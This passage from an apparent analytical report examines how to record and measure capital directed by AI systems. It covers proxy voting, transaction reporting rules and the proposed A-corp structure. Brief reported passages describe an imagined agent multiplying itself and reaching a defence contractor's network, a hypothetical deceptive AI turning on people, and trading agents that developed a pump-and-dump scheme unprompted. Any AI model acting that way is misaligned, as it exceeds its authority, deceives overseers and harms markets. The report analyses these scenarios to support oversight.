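- Some guidelines prescribe the vote. The administrator can depart from one after reviewing the views of the portfolio or stewardship staff, and has to keep a record.
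- Other matters, such as executive pay and mergers, need a decision case by case. The administrator sends some of these to portfolio managers and settles others from the firm's experience of similar votes.
- In certain cases the firm delegates the decision to an outside voting service, for example when it has a conflict of interest or when only certain index portfolios hold the share.

Proxy IQ probably has no discretion when it applies a prescribed guideline, and it is an adviser when it recommends a vote on a merger and a portfolio manager decides. It could gain real authority over the case-by-case votes that don't go to portfolio managers if the administrator accepted its recommendations without reading them. If twenty people handled 3,000 meetings of ten items each over sixty working days, each person would have 25 items a day, or about twenty minutes per item. That would be enough time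 to review routine items, but a disputed merger would take much longer. JPMorgan's actual staffing and workload could be quite different.

The third group of votes is hard to reconcile with the memo, which claims that JPMorgan no longer relies on any external proxy advisers in the US. Under the guidelines, JPMorgan delegates all the voting for one family of index strategies to an outside service, along with votes on US mutual funds that other firms run. It also has outside services administer the voting instructions for every company. The two documents may be consistent, because a voting service needn't be a proxy adviser. But for the votes that JPMorgan delegates completely, the outside service has the voting power, and whether an AI directs those votes depends on how the service works. According to the Mondaq article, Glass Lewis says some newer competitors offer "completely AI-driven"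 voting services. It considers these services unproven, though as a competitor it has an obvious interest in that judgement.

A record of JPMorgan's votes in 2026 would help only a little. The firm doesn't seem to have published an account of what Proxy IQ contributed to them. In August its J.P. Morgan Asset Management stewardship page still gave engagement statistics for 2025, while BlackRock has published a report on its votes from July 2025 to June 2026. US funds and some other investors also report votes to the SEC on Form N-PX. Bank OZK's *Form N-PX Proxy Voting Record* (2026), for example, has columns for the company, the meeting date, the matter, the shares voted, the shares on loan and how the bank voted, but none for whether a person or a program made the choice.

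Voting differences within the firm could be more revealing. The guidelines let each portfolio team vote its clients' shares differently from other teams. If teams often split on the same proposal, that would suggest people are deciding, since a single tool applying a single policy would tend to give every team the same answer. Uniform votes wouldn't show that a tool is deciding, because the teams may simply agree.

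The classification affects a lot of capital. ESG Today reports that JPMorgan's asset and wealth management business has more than $4.5 trillion in assets, while Torrenzano gives more than $7 trillion for the asset manager. Neither figure is the value of the US shares that the manager votes. On the available evidence, none of those shares should be counted as voted by an AI, though some may belong in a separate count of votes over which AI has real authority.

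### Wells Fargo's policy engine

Wells Fargo (2026) announced its own voting system for wealth management clients three weeks after JPMorgan's change. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the wealth management business had also cut ties with ISS, but couldn't verify it. News coverage has often mentioned the two banks together, which could lead readers to count both as cases of AI voting.

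Wells Fargo's announcement says the bank will direct votes according to its own policy and voting instructions, and the financial technology company Broadridge will supply research and carry out the votes through what it calls a custom policy engine. The announcement doesn't mention AI. It also doesn't explain whether the bank's rules settle every vote or, if some votes call for judgement, who exercises it.

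The system also covers much less than the $2.5 trillion of client assets that the announcement gives for the whole wealth business. It applies only where the bank has both investment discretion and authority to vote. Romanek's *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors* points out that it excludes Wells Fargo's mutual funds, because Allspring Global Investments manages those funds and votes the shares they hold.

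### How chatbots would vote in a boardroom contest

Most shareholder votes are routine, but in a proxy contest an activist investor proposes its own candidates for the board, and shareholders choose between them and the company's candidates. For *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, the communications firm Kekst CNC asked four AI chatbots, including Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, to recommend votes in contests from 2023 to 2025. The firm advises on such contests, and its report urges companies to write their announcements with AI readers in mind, so the firm stands to gain if clients worry about the results.

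| Adviser or outcome | Share of contests that went management's way |
|---|---|
| Four chatbots, average | 37% |
| Perplexity, the most favourable to management | 41% |
| Gemini, the least favourable | 23% |
| ISS | 56% |
| Glass Lewis | 55% |
| Actual results | 59% |

In the other contests, the chatbots supported the activist's candidates or a mixture from both sides. Kekst CNC concludes that AI tilts towards activists and that companies should treat each chatbot as a separate adviser with its own tendencies. The averages support the first claim better than the second. If the 37% gives each chatbot equal weight, the two whose scores aren't in the table must each have scored about 40% or 41%. So three of the four supported management almost equally often, and Gemini was the exception. Those three might still have disagreed about which contests management should win.

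ISS supported management in 56% of contests and management won 59%, but these similar figures don't show how closely shareholders followed ISS. If both figures covered the same contests, ISS's advice could have matched the result in anywhere from 15% to 97% of them.

The chatbots weren't independent of the human advisers either. Well over half of their answers cited the recommendations of ISS or Glass Lewis as a deciding factor, so an investor who replaces a proxy adviser with a chatbot may still be following the adviser indirectly. Because the contests were already over, the chatbots could also have had access to the results, or commentary on them, which makes the study a doubtful guide to what they would recommend before a vote.

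Kekst CNC put identical questions to each chatbot at different times and from different places, and found that a single chatbot changed its vote at least once in 38% of the contests. Asking for a recommendation evidently doesn't determine the answer, so if a fund sent such answers straight to the ballot, the chatbot would have discretion, and the fund's vote might depend on the day it asked. A detailed policy would presumably make the answers more consistent and leave less discretion. Glass Lewis takes this approach in part of its work. Its paper *The Fiduciary Test for AI in Proxy Voting* describes combining language models with rule-based systems for tasks where the same facts must always give the same result.

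Nobody gave the chatbots in this study shares to vote, so they all acted as advisers. The study is evidence about what might happen if chatbots could vote shares.

### Voting with the board automatically

Shares can also be voted automatically, without any AI judgement. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) describes programmes in which individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the company's board recommends. SEC staff cleared the first, for Exxon Mobil, in September 2025. They cleared versions for Goldman Sachs and Tesla on 28 and 29 September 2026, and said that any company running its programme in the same way could rely on the Tesla letter.

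The software behind such a programme has no discretion, since it votes the enrolled shares as the board recommends. In Goldman's version, shareholders can still change their vote on a particular proposal or leave the programme, but if they do nothing, the directors' choice takes effect. The programme therefore moves voting power from individual shareholders towards the board and gives none to AI.

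The programme could still change results because so many individuals don't vote. Their turnout is about 30%, compared with roughly 77% for institutions. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and individuals own 30 million of them, about the proportion at Goldman. At those rates, individuals cast 9 million votes and institutions 53.9 million, for a total of 62.9 million. A proposal that the board opposes wins with 52%, or 32.7 million votes. If holders of 5 million previously unvoted shares join the programme, adding 5 million votes against the proposal, the total rises to 67.9 million and support falls to 48%. The proposal then fails, even though nobody changed their mind about it.

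Companies made little use of these programmes in 2026, and shareholder activists object that the only instruction on offer favours management. According to the SEC staff's guidance of 8 October, companies don't have to offer alternatives, but a programme could, with certain caveats, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. If those recommendations came from an AI system that judged each proposal itself, and nobody reviewed them, a standing instruction to follow them would give the system voting power, even if the software that cast the votes were exactly the same as Tesla's.

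### When a vote can change the result

A shareholder's influence over a company's decisions can differ from its percentage of the votes. Suppose three shareholders have 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, and a simple majority decides. Any two of them form a majority, so the smallest shareholder has as much power as either of the others. If one of the large shareholders bought another 2% from the other, it would have 51%, and the smallest shareholder's vote would never affect the outcome.

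An AI that directs a share *a* of the votes cast is pivotal, meaning that changing its votes would change the result, when support among the other voters is between (0.5 − *a*)/(1 − *a*) and 0.5/(1 − *a*). Below that range the proposal fails even if the AI votes for it, and above that range it passes even if the AI votes against it.

| Share of votes the AI directs | It decides if support among other voters is between |
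|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% and 50.5% |
| 4% | 47.9% and 52.1% |
| 10% | 44.4% and 55.6% |
| 30% | 28.6% and 71.4% |
| 51% | 0% and 100% |

Support for most shareholder proposals falls well outside the narrower ranges. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports average support of 27.9% in 2026. If the other voters supported a proposal at that rate, even an AI with 30% of the votes would fall just short of passing it. Some proposals came much closer to passing, though, and a small holding can decide those. Even a pivotal vote may not be binding. For example, American shareholders' votes on executive pay are advisory, so a defeat puts pressure on the board but doesn't cancel the bonus.

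The working definition is hard to apply to voting because it requires a choice between materially different outcomes. If the outcome is what happens to the company, an AI that votes 1% of the shares almost never has such a choice, and the same is true of nearly all human shareholders. But under Rule 13d-3, someone who can vote a share has voting power whether or not the vote is likely to affect the result. It seems better to treat the vote itself as the outcome, so that an AI free to vote for or against a proposal has discretion. It also seems better to record separately how likely its votes are to decide the result, because that can change from one meeting to the next while the AI's mandate stays the same.

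The same reasoning would apply to an AI system with a seat on a company's board. If the board didn't count its vote, the system would only be an adviser. If it had one of seven counted votes, it would decide the outcome when the other six directors split three against three. If those six voted independently and were equally likely to vote either way, this would happen 31% of the time (20 of 64 possible combinations). It would happen much less often if the directors usually agreed with one another. The AI could never pass a decision alone, so it would share power over the company's capital, like the holder of one key to a shared wallet.

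An AI is more likely to decide a vote if several investors use it. Ten managers with 3% of the votes each would rarely decide a vote on their own, but if one model chose for all of them and gave each the same answer, it would control 30% of the votes. Kekst CNC expects many small and midsize institutions to rely on the same few chatbots. The Mondaq article predicts that votes will instead become more fragmented as managers leave the big proxy advisers and build their own systems. Both could be right if managers give different policies to the same model.

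The model also has less effect on the margin if it gives managers inconsistent answers. If seven of the ten managers received the answer "for" and three received "against", the model would still direct 30% of the votes, but it would add only 12 percentage points to the margin, compared with 30 if all ten had received the same answer.

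## Recording which AI directs which capital

If ten fund managers let the same model decide how to vote their funds' shares, a record of control could list ten AI agents or one, because "an AI" can mean a model, a single running copy of it, or an agent configured with instructions, tools and an account. The same difficulty arises in trading, payments and lending. A record could also name a company, such as the firm that deploys the agent or the developer that can update the model.

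### One holder or a thousand

Suppose ten investment firms each run 100 trading agents. All thousand agents use the same model, and each has discretion over one customer's $50,000 account. The table shows how the record of these accounts would change with the choice of holder.

| The record names | Number of holders | Largest holding |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | $50 million |
| Each running copy | Changes from hour to hour | $50,000 |
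| Each configured agent | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| The firm that deploys the agents | 10 | $5 million |
| The developer of the model | 1 | $50 million, plus whatever its other models direct |

The total is $50 million in every case, provided the record counts each account once, so attribution affects how concentrated control appears but not how much of it there is. The exception is a record that names only companies, which would show people and firms directing all the capital and AI directing none. A court may want such a record to find someone to pay damages, but it is no use for measuring the wedge.

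Running copies of an AI make poor holders of control rights because a firm's software may start a copy when there is work to do and shut it down a minute later. On a Sunday, when the stock market is closed, no copies might be running, although every customer's mandate would still be in force.

Naming the model would show that the thousand accounts all use it. If the model tends to buy technology shares, that may affect all of them. But two agents using the same model can hold opposite positions, because one customer asked for low risk and another for high risk. An update from the developer could move many accounts from shares to bonds within a week, but the developer still wouldn't have chosen what any particular account holds.

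The configured agent seems the best unit to record, because the principal's mandate applies to it rather than to the model in general. If each entry also lists the model, the developer and the deploying firm, anyone can later group the entries by any of these, much as researchers group shareholdings by family.

### A company for AIs to run

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up her home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheaper agents to test nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents tell her that her home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved connecting to that network.

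Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each action by an AI to a human principal, much as banks have to know who their customers are. "Thick" identification sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. They argue that the law needs both, because people can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. The law should therefore be able to penalise an agent directly, for instance by taking money that the agent needs. The penalty has to reach the right agent. Punishing Anna for her twin Betty's misbehaviour gives Betty no reason to stop if she doesn't care about Anna.

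One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AIs run and identified people own. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and the law would attribute an action to the A-corp only if the key, or a more limited credential issued with it, authorised the action. An AI manager with the key could let one copy of itself inspect settings without changing them and let another spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check the credential against a public registry, which could also list limits on the assets, amounts, markets and dates that each credential covers.

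The record would then name the A-corp, so nobody would have to decide whether seventeen copies of an AI are one agent or seventeen. Arbel and colleagues also expect each A-corp to start behaving like a single agent. Its AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so it has a reason to give wide powers only to AIs that share them. A-corps whose managers choose badly would waste their resources and fail.

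This arrangement would still separate control from cash-flow rights, because people would own the A-corp and keep those rights. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an A-corp might pay its AI workers by letting them spend some of its resources on their own goals. That resembles a small cash-flow right, but the workers would have no legal standing to keep the money, and the human owner could take it out as a dividend first.

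### Objections to the A-corp

Some legal scholars would rather the law focus on people. Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because criminals would have the most use for them. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would help prevent crime because every action would be traceable to a known owner. Maarten Herbosch has argued that agents still need constant human consultation, which weakens the case for giving them legal standing. Arbel and colleagues consider this already out of date.

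They also answer the objection that they treat software as a person. They argue that an agent that changes course when one route becomes more expensive will respond to penalties, whether or not it feels anything. A more worrying possibility is that a deceptive AI would behave well while its A-corp grew rich and then turn against people. They reply that legal authorities could see and confiscate resources held in an A-corp, whereas an AI without one would look for less visible ways to acquire them.

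The prediction that A-corps will become coherent agents is harder to rely on, because it holds only if AI managers can judge other AIs' goals or competition has had time to remove the managers that can't. A record of which AI directs which capital has to work before either happens.

A valid signature shows that someone used the A-corp's credential, but not who made the choice. An employee or thief with a copy of the key could place an order that appears to come from the AI. If every signed action is attributed to the A-corp, a court knows which company owes damages, but a researcher still doesn't know whether an AI exercised discretion.

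Counting A-corps could be misleading too. Owners would normally risk only the money they put in, so someone with $1 million might create a hundred A-corps with $10,000 each and expose only $10,000 at a time. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registration and capital to discourage this, and point out that AT&T hasn't set up millions of subsidiaries. But at $50 per registration, registering all hundred would cost only $5,000, or 0.5% of the $1 million.

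### Algorithms in transaction reports

A-corps are only a proposal, but securities regulators already collect records that name algorithms. Investment firms in the EU and the UK must report their trades in financial instruments. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which has had separate EU and UK versions since Brexit, a report identifies the person or computer algorithm responsible for each of two decisions within the firm. Article 8 covers the investment decision, and Article 9 covers execution, including the choice of trading venue. According to the preamble, either a person or an algorithm may be responsible for market abuse.

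Firms identify people by their nationality and a national identifier. For an algorithm, they make up a code of up to 50 characters, according to the list of fields published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590 ANNEX I* (2017). Article 8 sets three conditions for the code:

- It must be unique to each set of code or trading strategy that makes up the algorithm, whatever the algorithm trades and wherever it trades.
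- The firm must use it consistently for that algorithm or version.
- The firm can't reuse it later for a different algorithm.

It isn't clear how many codes the thousand agents would need. A firm whose hundred agents run the same program might give them all one code, but it would need a hundred if each customer's instructions amount to a separate trading strategy. Either way, the ten firms would make up their codes independently, so a regulator couldn't tell from the codes that all the agents used one model. The rule is also hard to apply when a developer updates a model on its own servers, because the agents may start to trade differently while the firm's program and written strategy stay the same.

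When several people at a firm make an investment decision together, Article 8 requires the firm to name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it has set in advance. Article 9 applies the same rule to execution by any mixture of people and algorithms. Article 8 mentions only people, so it leaves open whom to name when an AI agent proposes an investment and a manager approves it. A firm could name the manager every time, even if her approval is a formality.

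Transaction reports may omit an algorithm supplied by another firm. *Transaction reporting* (2020), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says that a firm executing a trade through another firm's algorithm should report whichever of its own employees or algorithms was primarily responsible for using it. The firm should leave out the code that identifies the other firm's algorithm. The provider enters that code in its own report, but only if the rules require it to file one. ESMA's answer concerns execution, but if firms treated investment decisions in the same way, the report on a rented AI agent's trade would name the employee who switched the agent on.

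Reports also omit customers' own AI agents, because the fields for algorithms apply only within the investment firm. Another field identifies anyone who decides for the buyer under a power of representation, but it accepts only a personal identifier or a company's code. If a customer connects her AI agent to a broker, the report would presumably show her as the buyer and omit the agent.

Even a complete entry doesn't show whether the algorithm is an AI system or how much discretion it has. A formula that keeps an account at 60% shares gets the same kind of code as a language model that can buy anything. One exemption in the regulation does depend on whether the investor makes an investment decision at the time. It covers events such as the expiry of a derivative on terms set in advance, but not a purchase that follows mechanically from a formula, which the firm must report.

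The reports also cover trades rather than holdings. An agent that buys $10 million of bonds in January and holds them until June would appear in January's reports but not in those from February to May, although it could sell the bonds on any day in that period.

### Shorter reports in the UK and the EU

Regulators in both places want to simplify these reports. The UK's new rules cut the number of fields from 65 to 52 and take effect on 3 April 2028, according to the FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026). The removed fields include option characteristics, maturity dates and the indicators for waivers and short selling, according to FinTech Global's *UK slashes transaction reporting scope in FCA reset*.

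The FCA will probably keep the fields for investment and execution decisions. PwC describes a new code that a trading venue may use when it reports for a firm outside the regime, instead of identifying the individual who made the decision. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) links the code to these two fields, and the FCA is unlikely to create a code for fields it intends to delete. Its consultation on the detailed format, planned for October 2026, should settle whether the fields stay.

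ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026) recommends a single EU framework in which firms report each transaction once, but leaves the choice of fields until later. ESMA wants to keep the data that regulators use and reconsider data of marginal value. In the meantime, it proposes to discourage national regulators from taking action over mistakes in certain existing fields, according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings* (2026). If those fields included the algorithm fields, firms would have much less reason to keep their algorithm codes accurate.

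### Holdings, payment mandates and surveys

Form 13F, the quarterly list of holdings that large investment managers file in the United States, is better suited to measuring capital at a particular date. For each security, a manager reports the amount held at the end of the quarter and whether its investment discretion is sole or shared. Other columns divide the shares by whether the manager has sole, shared or no voting authority. A manager that chose 100,000 shares for its clients but can vote only 60,000 would report sole discretion over all of them, sole voting authority over 60,000 and none over 40,000.

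The form is public and separates investment power from voting power. But it records managers' discretion without showing who exercises it inside the firm, so a manager whose AI agents picked every share would still enter "sole".

Signed payment mandates record limits in more detail. The public key in a mandate distinguishes one agent from another but doesn't identify which model the agent runs on.

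*IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session, with details about the system attached. Arbel and colleagues cite it as a scheme that could solve the "thin" problem of finding a responsible person, but not the "thick" problem of telling which instances are working towards the same goal. A record of capital could use these identifiers if each one were also linked to a mandate. Without mandates, the record would list many short-lived instances but not how much capital each one directed.

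Surveys can cover activities that no register records. The Bank of England and the FCA asked financial firms about automated decisions in their 2024 survey of AI. About 55% of the reported uses involved some automated decision-making, and 2% were fully autonomous. These are percentages of uses, not of money, so a system that lends £1 billion without approval counts the same as one that sorts complaints. The firms also classified their own systems.

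### A specimen record

A minimal record of which AI directs which capital could combine parts of all these documents. In this invented example, Alder Foods has $12 million that it won't need for a year, and it hires a firm, Quay Treasury, to invest the money with an AI agent.

| Entry | Alder Foods' agent |
|---|---|
| Principal | Alder Foods |
| Agent identifier | QUAY-0417 |
| Model and version | Larch 4.2, from the developer Larch Labs |
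| Deployer | Quay Treasury |
| Assets covered | Reserve account at Alder's bank, $12 million |
| Kind of power | Investment only; no power to vote, lend or pay outsiders |
| Limits | US government bonds of up to ten years and two money-market funds; no borrowing |
| Approval rule | Alder's finance director has to approve any order above $3 million |
| Start date | 1 September 2026, for one year |
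| Who can revoke, and how fast | Alder or Quay, within ten minutes; the bank, within one working day |

These entries show that the agent directs the whole $12 million, because it can move all the money through orders of $3 million or less and the available investments differ materially. If interest rates rose by one percentage point, ten-year bonds would lose roughly 8% of their value, or $960,000 on the full account, while the money-market funds would lose almost nothing.

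The record lists the assets, limits and approval rule, which are facts an auditor can check. It leaves out discretion because Quay would have to make a judgement to record that. Researchers can apply their own threshold for a material difference. The approval rule also shows where to test whether a reviewer has real authority.

If Quay replaces Larch 4.2 with Larch 4.3, the agent keeps its identifier and the record adds the new version with its date. Arbel and colleagues call this kind of difficulty the Theseus problem, after the ship whose planks are replaced one by one. They doubt that any general theory shows how much an agent can change and still be the same agent. The record doesn't need such a theory if it follows the convention that an entry lasts as long as the mandate. The date of the new version still matters because it lets someone check whether many agents changed their investments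 when the model changed.

Suppose an AI agent directs $12 million in bonds and starts three helper copies that each invest $1 million of it. The record should log the copies' credentials under the main agent's entry, because listing them as separate holdings would count $3 million twice and raise the total to $15 million. If one agent chose the bonds and another had to approve each order, the record should list both agents against the same $12 million.

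### Cost and confidentiality

Detailed reporting is expensive. The FCA (2026) estimates that transaction reporting costs the UK industry £493 million a year and expects its changes to reduce this to about £385 million. ESMA (2026) estimates that reporting each transaction only once would save between €250 million and €1.0 billion a year in the EU.

Dividing the UK's £493 million by 65 fields gives about £7.6 million per field. On that basis, adding one field to mark AI systems and another for the model would cost about £15 million a year. This estimate is probably too high, because much of the cost doesn't depend on the number of fields. Still, regulators have just removed thirteen fields, so they would want a good reason to add two.

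A record of which AI directs which capital could help regulators investigate market abuse. Arbel and colleagues cite work by David Byrd in which AI trading agents, without being asked, developed a pump-and-dump strategy, pushing up a share's price before selling. If agents at ten firms did this in the same week, a regulator would want to know whether they shared a model.

A separate register of mandates would need far fewer entries than a system that reports every trade. An agent that makes 200 trades a day for 250 days generates 50,000 transaction reports, but its mandate needs one record and perhaps a dozen amendments.

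Publishing the full record could harm the principal. A thief who knew about Alder's approval rule would keep each order below $3 million. A seller who knew that a shopping agent could spend $10,000 would have little reason to accept $7,000. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, a shop wouldn't ordinarily learn the principal's name, just as it needn't know who is behind a card payment. But the registry would make the agent's permissions public. It could instead confirm only whether a payment is within the agent's limit, though a seller might still find the limit by trying several prices. To measure how much capital AI agents direct, regulators would only need to hold the records and publish totals.

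### False entries and small mandates

Firms would fill in the records themselves, and some would have reasons to misreport. A fund that advertises its use of AI might describe a fixed formula as an agent, and a lender that wants to avoid rules on automated decisions might describe an agent as a tool for its staff.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because some agents would present false credentials and some of the businesses they dealt with would prefer not to check them closely. They would eventually require agents to register before taking significant actions, and businesses to check the registration.

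Auditors could also take a sample of, say, fifty AI mandate records and compare each with the permissions on the agent's key. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* already requires firms to check their trading records against samples of the data that regulators received. The audit would catch a false spending limit more easily than a false approval rule, because a bank's settings show what an agent can spend but not whether anyone reads its proposals.

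A reporting threshold would spare people with small accounts, but it would also give firms a reason to split their mandates. If only mandates of $100,000 or more needed a record, a company could divide $10 million among 101 agents, with about $99,000 each, and report nothing. Adding up all of a principal's mandates before applying the threshold would prevent this. US law takes a similar approach with Form 13F, which managers must file based on the total across all the accounts they have discretion over.

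Adding up capital by principal would still miss the thousand customers with $50,000 each, because each is below the threshold. Adding it up by deployer as well would bring in the ten investment firms, which each run agents with $5 million in total. But if the customers set up their own agents, no investment firm would report them, and the $50 million would go unrecorded unless the brokers or the developer had to report it.

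## Adding the records up into a measure of AI direction

A record of each mandate shows how much capital one agent can move, and adding the records up would show how much AI moves altogether. A plain sum would treat an agent that acts alone the same as one whose proposals a loan officer sometimes reads, so each amount needs a weight. Let Kᵢ be the capital that record i covers and wᵢ the share of it over which the AI has real authority. Then:

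AI-directed capital = w₁K₁ + w₂K₂ + … + wₙKₙ

AI-direction wedge = (AI-directed capital ÷ all capital) − AI's share of cash-flow rights

The weight is 1 if the AI's choices take effect without a further human decision, and 0 if a person properly considers every proposal. If people sign some proposals unread, the weight is the share of the money that those unread proposals cover. This makes the sum a little broader than the working definition, so the money that AI can move alone should still be shown separately.

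The wedge is a difference rather than a ratio because AI's share of cash-flow rights, which would be the denominator, is zero. If the law later let AI systems own 5% of all capital while they directed 50%, the wedge would be 45 percentage points.

Taxes wouldn't necessarily shrink the wedge. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments could tax and redistribute the assets of AI-run companies, as one reply to the objection that such companies could leave AIs in control of much of the economy. But redistribution moves wealth from some people to others, so the wedge would shrink only if the new owners managed the money themselves or hired other people to do it.

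### An economy worth $100 million

The table shows an invented economy in which people own everything. The funds hold shares in foreign companies, so no part of the $100 million is a claim on another part.

| Part | Capital | Who invests or lends it | Who votes the shares | AI-directed capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a share fund | $20m | An AI | People | $20m |
| B, a share fund | $30m | People | An AI | $0 |
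| C, company cash | $10m | An AI, among approved funds | No shares | $10m |
| D, a loan book | $25m | Officers sign an AI's recommendations (weight 0.8) | No shares | $20m |
| E, everything else | $15m | People | No shares | $0 |

AI directs $50 million of investment and lending, so the wedge is 50 points. It can move $30 million of this without a signature, and the other $20 million is its share of the loan book. These amounts assume that the approved funds in C include a bond fund that could lose 6% in a bad quarter, so the AI's choice of fund is material. They also assume that the AI in D recommends which existing loans to sell as well as which new ones to make.

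Voting needs its own figure. An AI votes $30 million of the $50 million in shares, or 60%, which gives a voting wedge of 60 points. Adding this $30 million to the $50 million would give $80 million. If fund A's AI also gained the right to vote its shares, the sum would reach $100 million, and AI would appear to direct the whole economy, even though people would still choose B's investments, run all of E and decide a fifth of D.

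The 60% also doesn't mean that the AI can win votes. If Fund B owned 1% of each company it invests in, its votes would rarely change the outcome. The kind of vote also matters. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), a manager that votes only on routine matters, such as the choice of accountant or an uncontested election of directors, should report that it has no voting authority. If B's AI handled only those votes and left mergers and contested elections to staff, the same convention would reduce the 60% to zero.

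### From $20 million to $85 million

Other ways to add up the same economy give very different totals.

| Convention | Parts included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed, and the AI's choice could change the value by at least 10% | A | $20m |
| No approval needed, and the AI's choice could change the value by at least 1% | A and C | $30m |
| Weighted, with only this year's new loans in D | A, C and 0.8 × $5m | $34m |
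| Weighted, with the whole loan book | A, C and 0.8 × $25m | $50m |
| Any AI power at all, unweighted | A, B, C and D | $85m |

Researchers who agree on every fact can still reach totals as far apart as $20 million and $85 million if they use different conventions. Errors in the weight matter much less. If the lender tested its reviewers with fifty planted files, as in the earlier example, D's weight could plausibly be from 0.66 to 0.90, which would put the weighted total between $46.5 million and $52.5 million. Researchers would therefore gain more from agreeing on conventions than from measuring the weight precisely.

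The $34 million figure applies if the lender can't sell or change its existing loans. Only the $5 million it lends this year can then go to different borrowers, and the AI has real authority over $4 million of that. This treatment seems right for most loan books. Nobody can redirect the other $20 million in D, so AI directs 34% of all capital but 42.5% of the $80 million that somebody can still move. Researchers could use either percentage, as long as they report which one.

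The unweighted $85 million is the least useful as a measure of control because it includes B, where the AI can't buy or sell anything, and all the loans that officers examined themselves. It measures how much capital has an AI somewhere in the process.

The measure can count either the capital a mandate allows an agent to move or the capital it actually moves. Suppose the AI in C may move all $10 million but moved only $3 million last year. If the measure counts only capital moved, C adds $3 million and the weighted total falls to $43 million. The permitted amount is the better basis because the working definition includes unused powers, and leaving the other $7 million in place was also a decision by the AI.

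The limits can add up to more than the money available, though. If the company let two agents each move up to $8 million from the same $10 million account, the limits would total $16 million, but the agents could direct only $10 million.

### Trading volume and the money behind it

These totals all measure capital at a particular date, but companies usually publish figures for activity over a period. Neil McDonald, who runs the US business of the trading platform Moomoo, estimates in the Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents could execute about 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026. Moomoo introduced agentic trading only in April.

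The share of customers' money that agents would trade depends on how often they turn it over. If agents account for a share v of trading volume and turn over each dollar n times as often as other customers do, their share of the money is v ÷ (v + n(1 − v)). If v is 20%, that share would be 20% for agents that trade as often as other customers, 2.4% for agents that trade ten times as often, and a third for agents that trade half as often.

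A count of volume also doesn't show whether an agent chose a share or only placed the order. Dean Ahrens, an investor in the Hindustan Times article, uses an agent for a single options strategy. The agent searches trading data for large, aggressive bets, scores them and buys into the best one if it meets his criteria. His account has grown from $3,000 to $8,000. An outsider who knew the balance and the volume would still need to know how much of the $8,000 the strategy may use, and whether his criteria leave the agent any real choice.

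Counting agents would be no better a measure. Colin Edsman, another investor in the article, has three Claude agents. One looks for promising investments, one checks open positions before the market closes, and one writes a weekly performance report. None of these jobs, as described, includes placing trades, so the three agents might add nothing to AI-directed capital.

### Counting the same dollar twice

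Ownership chains can inflate the total. Suppose $6 million of fund A's $20 million were a 60% stake in the company that owns C's $10 million in cash, and that the company had no debts or other assets. The shares would be a claim on the cash, so adding A's $20 million to C's $10 million would count $6 million twice. Without the duplicate, A and C together contribute $24 million, and the economy contains $94 million instead of $100 million. AI then directs $44 million, and the wedge falls from 50 points to about 47.

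Each agent would still have a power the other lacked. Fund A's AI could sell the shares, and the company's AI could move the cash. The record should list both powers, but the total should include the $6 million only once.

The difficulty grows if fund A's AI can also vote. With 60% of the company's votes, it could elect a board that decides what happens to all $10 million. *The network of global corporate control* (2011), a study of ownership among transnational corporations, describes a threshold rule under which a shareholder with more than, for example, 50% has full control and the others have none. Under this rule, fund A's AI would count as controlling the whole $10 million through its $6 million in shares, but none of it if its stake fell to 49%. Longer chains need a further convention, such as the weakest-link rule. It seems best to record this indirect control with voting, because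 an AI that can elect a company's directors still can't transfer its cash.

Ownership loops, in which companies own parts of each other, are harder to analyze than ownership chains. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of ways to measure control, cites an index that Jacek Mercik and Krzysztof Łobos proposed for reciprocal ownership.

Delegation also forms chains. A saver's agent might put $1,000 into a fund whose holdings an AI picks, and one company in the fund might let an AI manage its cash. Three records could then mention the same $1,000. A reasonable rule would be to count a dollar once if at least one AI directs it, use the highest weight that applies, and list all the agents.

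Form 13F already prevents some double counting. If one manager's holdings appear in another's report, the first files a notice naming the other instead of listing the securities again. A fund that has lent out shares reports them, and the borrower doesn't. Even so, the reports can add up to more shares than exist, because the SEC tells managers to leave out short positions and not to subtract them from long ones. If fund A lent $5 million of shares to a short seller, who sold them to fund B, both funds would report the $5 million and nobody would report the short position. A register of AI mandates that copied these rules would overstate AI-directed capital in the same way whenever AI managed both funds.

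When agents share a model, the total stays the same but control is more concentrated by model. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares. Of the $50 million in the invented economy, A and D account for 40% each and C for 20%. With three different models, the index is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. If A and D used the same model, its share would be 80% and the index would rise to 0.68, even though each agent would control the same amount as before.

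### Which groups can decide

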